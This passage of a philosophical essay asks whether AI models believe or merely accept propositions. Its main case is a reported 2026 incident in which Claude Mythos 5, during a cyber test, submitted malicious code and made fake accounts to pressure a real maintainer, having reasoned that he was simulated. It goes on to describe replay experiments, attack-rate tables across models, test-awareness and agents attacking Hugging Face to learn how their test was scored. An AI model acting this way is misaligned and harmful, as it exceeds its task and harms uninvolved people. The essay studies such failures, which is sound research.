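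Friedman and Duede's main objection concerns the difference between believing something and merely accepting it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial, and reason carefully from that assumption, without believing it. The assumption guides what the lawyer says and fits with the rest of the case, so it has many of the features on the list. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across settings, while what we accept depends on what we are trying to do. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change the evidence and the stakes and observe what happens. Friedman and Duede therefore want them to combine internal tools with demanding tests of behaviour in many settings.

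Defenders of the internal approach can answer that whatever makes a state respond to evidence must be in the network, so someone who understood the network completely could predict how the state would vary without running the test. That seems right in principle, but nobody understands a large model that well, and a researcher would still have to check the prediction against behaviour.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* points out that behavioural evidence also has gaps, because a model may fail for lack of ability, and a model with bad goals may behave well when that is useful to it. The study therefore also used probes on GPT-OSS-20B. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the target, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. The model's internal activity contained more information about the layout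 and later moves before it wrote out its reasoning than afterwards, when the information was mostly about the next move.

Such a map helps to explain mistakes. If the model moves away from the target while its map has the target in the wrong place, the mistake comes from something like a belief. If the map is right, the mistake comes from something else, perhaps a tendency to move towards a key. As with Othello-GPT, altering the map itself would be a stronger test.

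### An attack on a stranger

The difference between believing and accepting became a practical matter in July 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project unrelated to the UK AISI cyber test it was taking. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but caused no real-world harm. In its reasoning, the model had described the people it was attacking as simulated.

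This could have been an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have prevented it. They took the summary the model was working from just before the attack and added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue, with another program inventing the results of its actions so that nobody could be harmed, or asked it about the situation.

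After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the scope of its task. But even with 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When they also added an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where they answered that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

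Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human maintainer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. By Bayes' rule, the file is not evidence if it is equally likely either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every instance they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable models from Anthropic made fewer such errors, so lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning. They suspect that the motive was to complete the task, but they describe their evidence for the cause as indirect. Anthropic described Claude's conduct in similar incidents as biased reasoning and recklessness.

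Everything in the replays was simulated, so the model's conclusion about the maintainer, which had been false in July, was true in the experiment. The model had much the same evidence both times, so the truth of its conclusion doesn't show whether it reasoned well.

The researchers also placed eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model stopped before doing so, they looked for the main reason in its written reasoning.

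| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
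| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both score zero, but their written reasons suggest that GPT-5.5 might have gone further if the attack had been easier. A count of attacks alone would not show this. The low scores of the newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret, because those models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Interpreting GPT-6 Astra's behaviour is complicated for a different reason, since it correctly stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

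This evidence relies heavily on what the models wrote, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour. Comparing the models' answers with their actions is more reliable, since both are behaviour.

### Four readings of the same behaviour

A free energy theorist can describe the case as a POMDP in which whether the maintainer is real is a hidden state and the added statements are observations. The model's answers suggest that its estimate changed, but its actions did not change. Järviniemi and colleagues do not analyse the case this way, but one possible explanation is that the model's preferences gave great weight to finishing the task and almost none to the welfare of strangers. The instruction not to attack had a large effect, so the preferences must also have given some weight to obedience. The plan looks like intentional behaviour in the technical sense of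 Friston and colleagues, because it aimed at an end state many steps away, and the model considered several routes in its reasoning and dropped those it found blocked.

Alternatively, one estimate may have controlled the model's answers and another its actions. Wilson and colleagues' framework gives an agent a single set of beliefs, so the model that answers and the model that acts would have to count as two agents under it. Nobody has found either estimate, or the preferences, inside Mythos 5. Until someone finds them and changes one without changing the others, these beliefs and desires are part of the observer's model of the system.

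Someone who takes the intentional stance asks which attribution best predicts behavior. If the model wants to finish the task, we would expect it to attack whatever it learns about the maintainer, and it did. We would also expect more attacks where there are fewer obstacles, which an experimenter could check. Investigators already work this way. METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly motivated by finding out how their test was scored, rather than by stealing the answers. It based this conclusion on the agents' messages and transcripts, and the conclusion does not depend on whether the agents experienced anything.

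It is harder to use the stance to work out what Mythos 5 believed. When drivers speed past a school against their own judgement, we usually still assume they know it is dangerous. But Mythos 5's view of the maintainer changed with what it was doing, and its errors always favoured carrying on, which is more like a lawyer accepting a client's innocence for the duration of a trial. On this reading, Mythos 5 accepted for the purposes of the task that the maintainer was simulated, without ever quite believing it.

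The distinction affects what the model did intentionally. If Mythos 5 acted on the assumption that the maintainer was simulated, it intentionally attacked the project but did not intentionally harm a real person, just as Davidson's woman did not intentionally alert the prowler. Its written reasoning doesn't settle whether it acted on that assumption. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

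An enactivist would object to the word "motivated" here, because Mythos 5 had nothing to lose by failing the test and success mattered only to the people who had set it. But those people did not want it to attack a stranger, so it was not simply carrying out their wishes. An enactivist can reply that training had rewarded completed tasks, and that a standard imposed from outside can produce results nobody intended, as when a badly adjusted governor makes a steam engine race. This explains the attack without giving the model a purpose of its own, but it is less useful than the intentional stance for predicting which obstacle the model would try to get round next.

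On Searle's view, the model believed neither that the maintainer was real nor that the maintainer was simulated, because nothing in it was a conscious thought or could become one. It produced two conflicting kinds of output in different circumstances, so there is no puzzle about what it really believed. A follower of Searle deciding whether to give the model access to the internet would still need the same experiments to find out when it was likely to attack.
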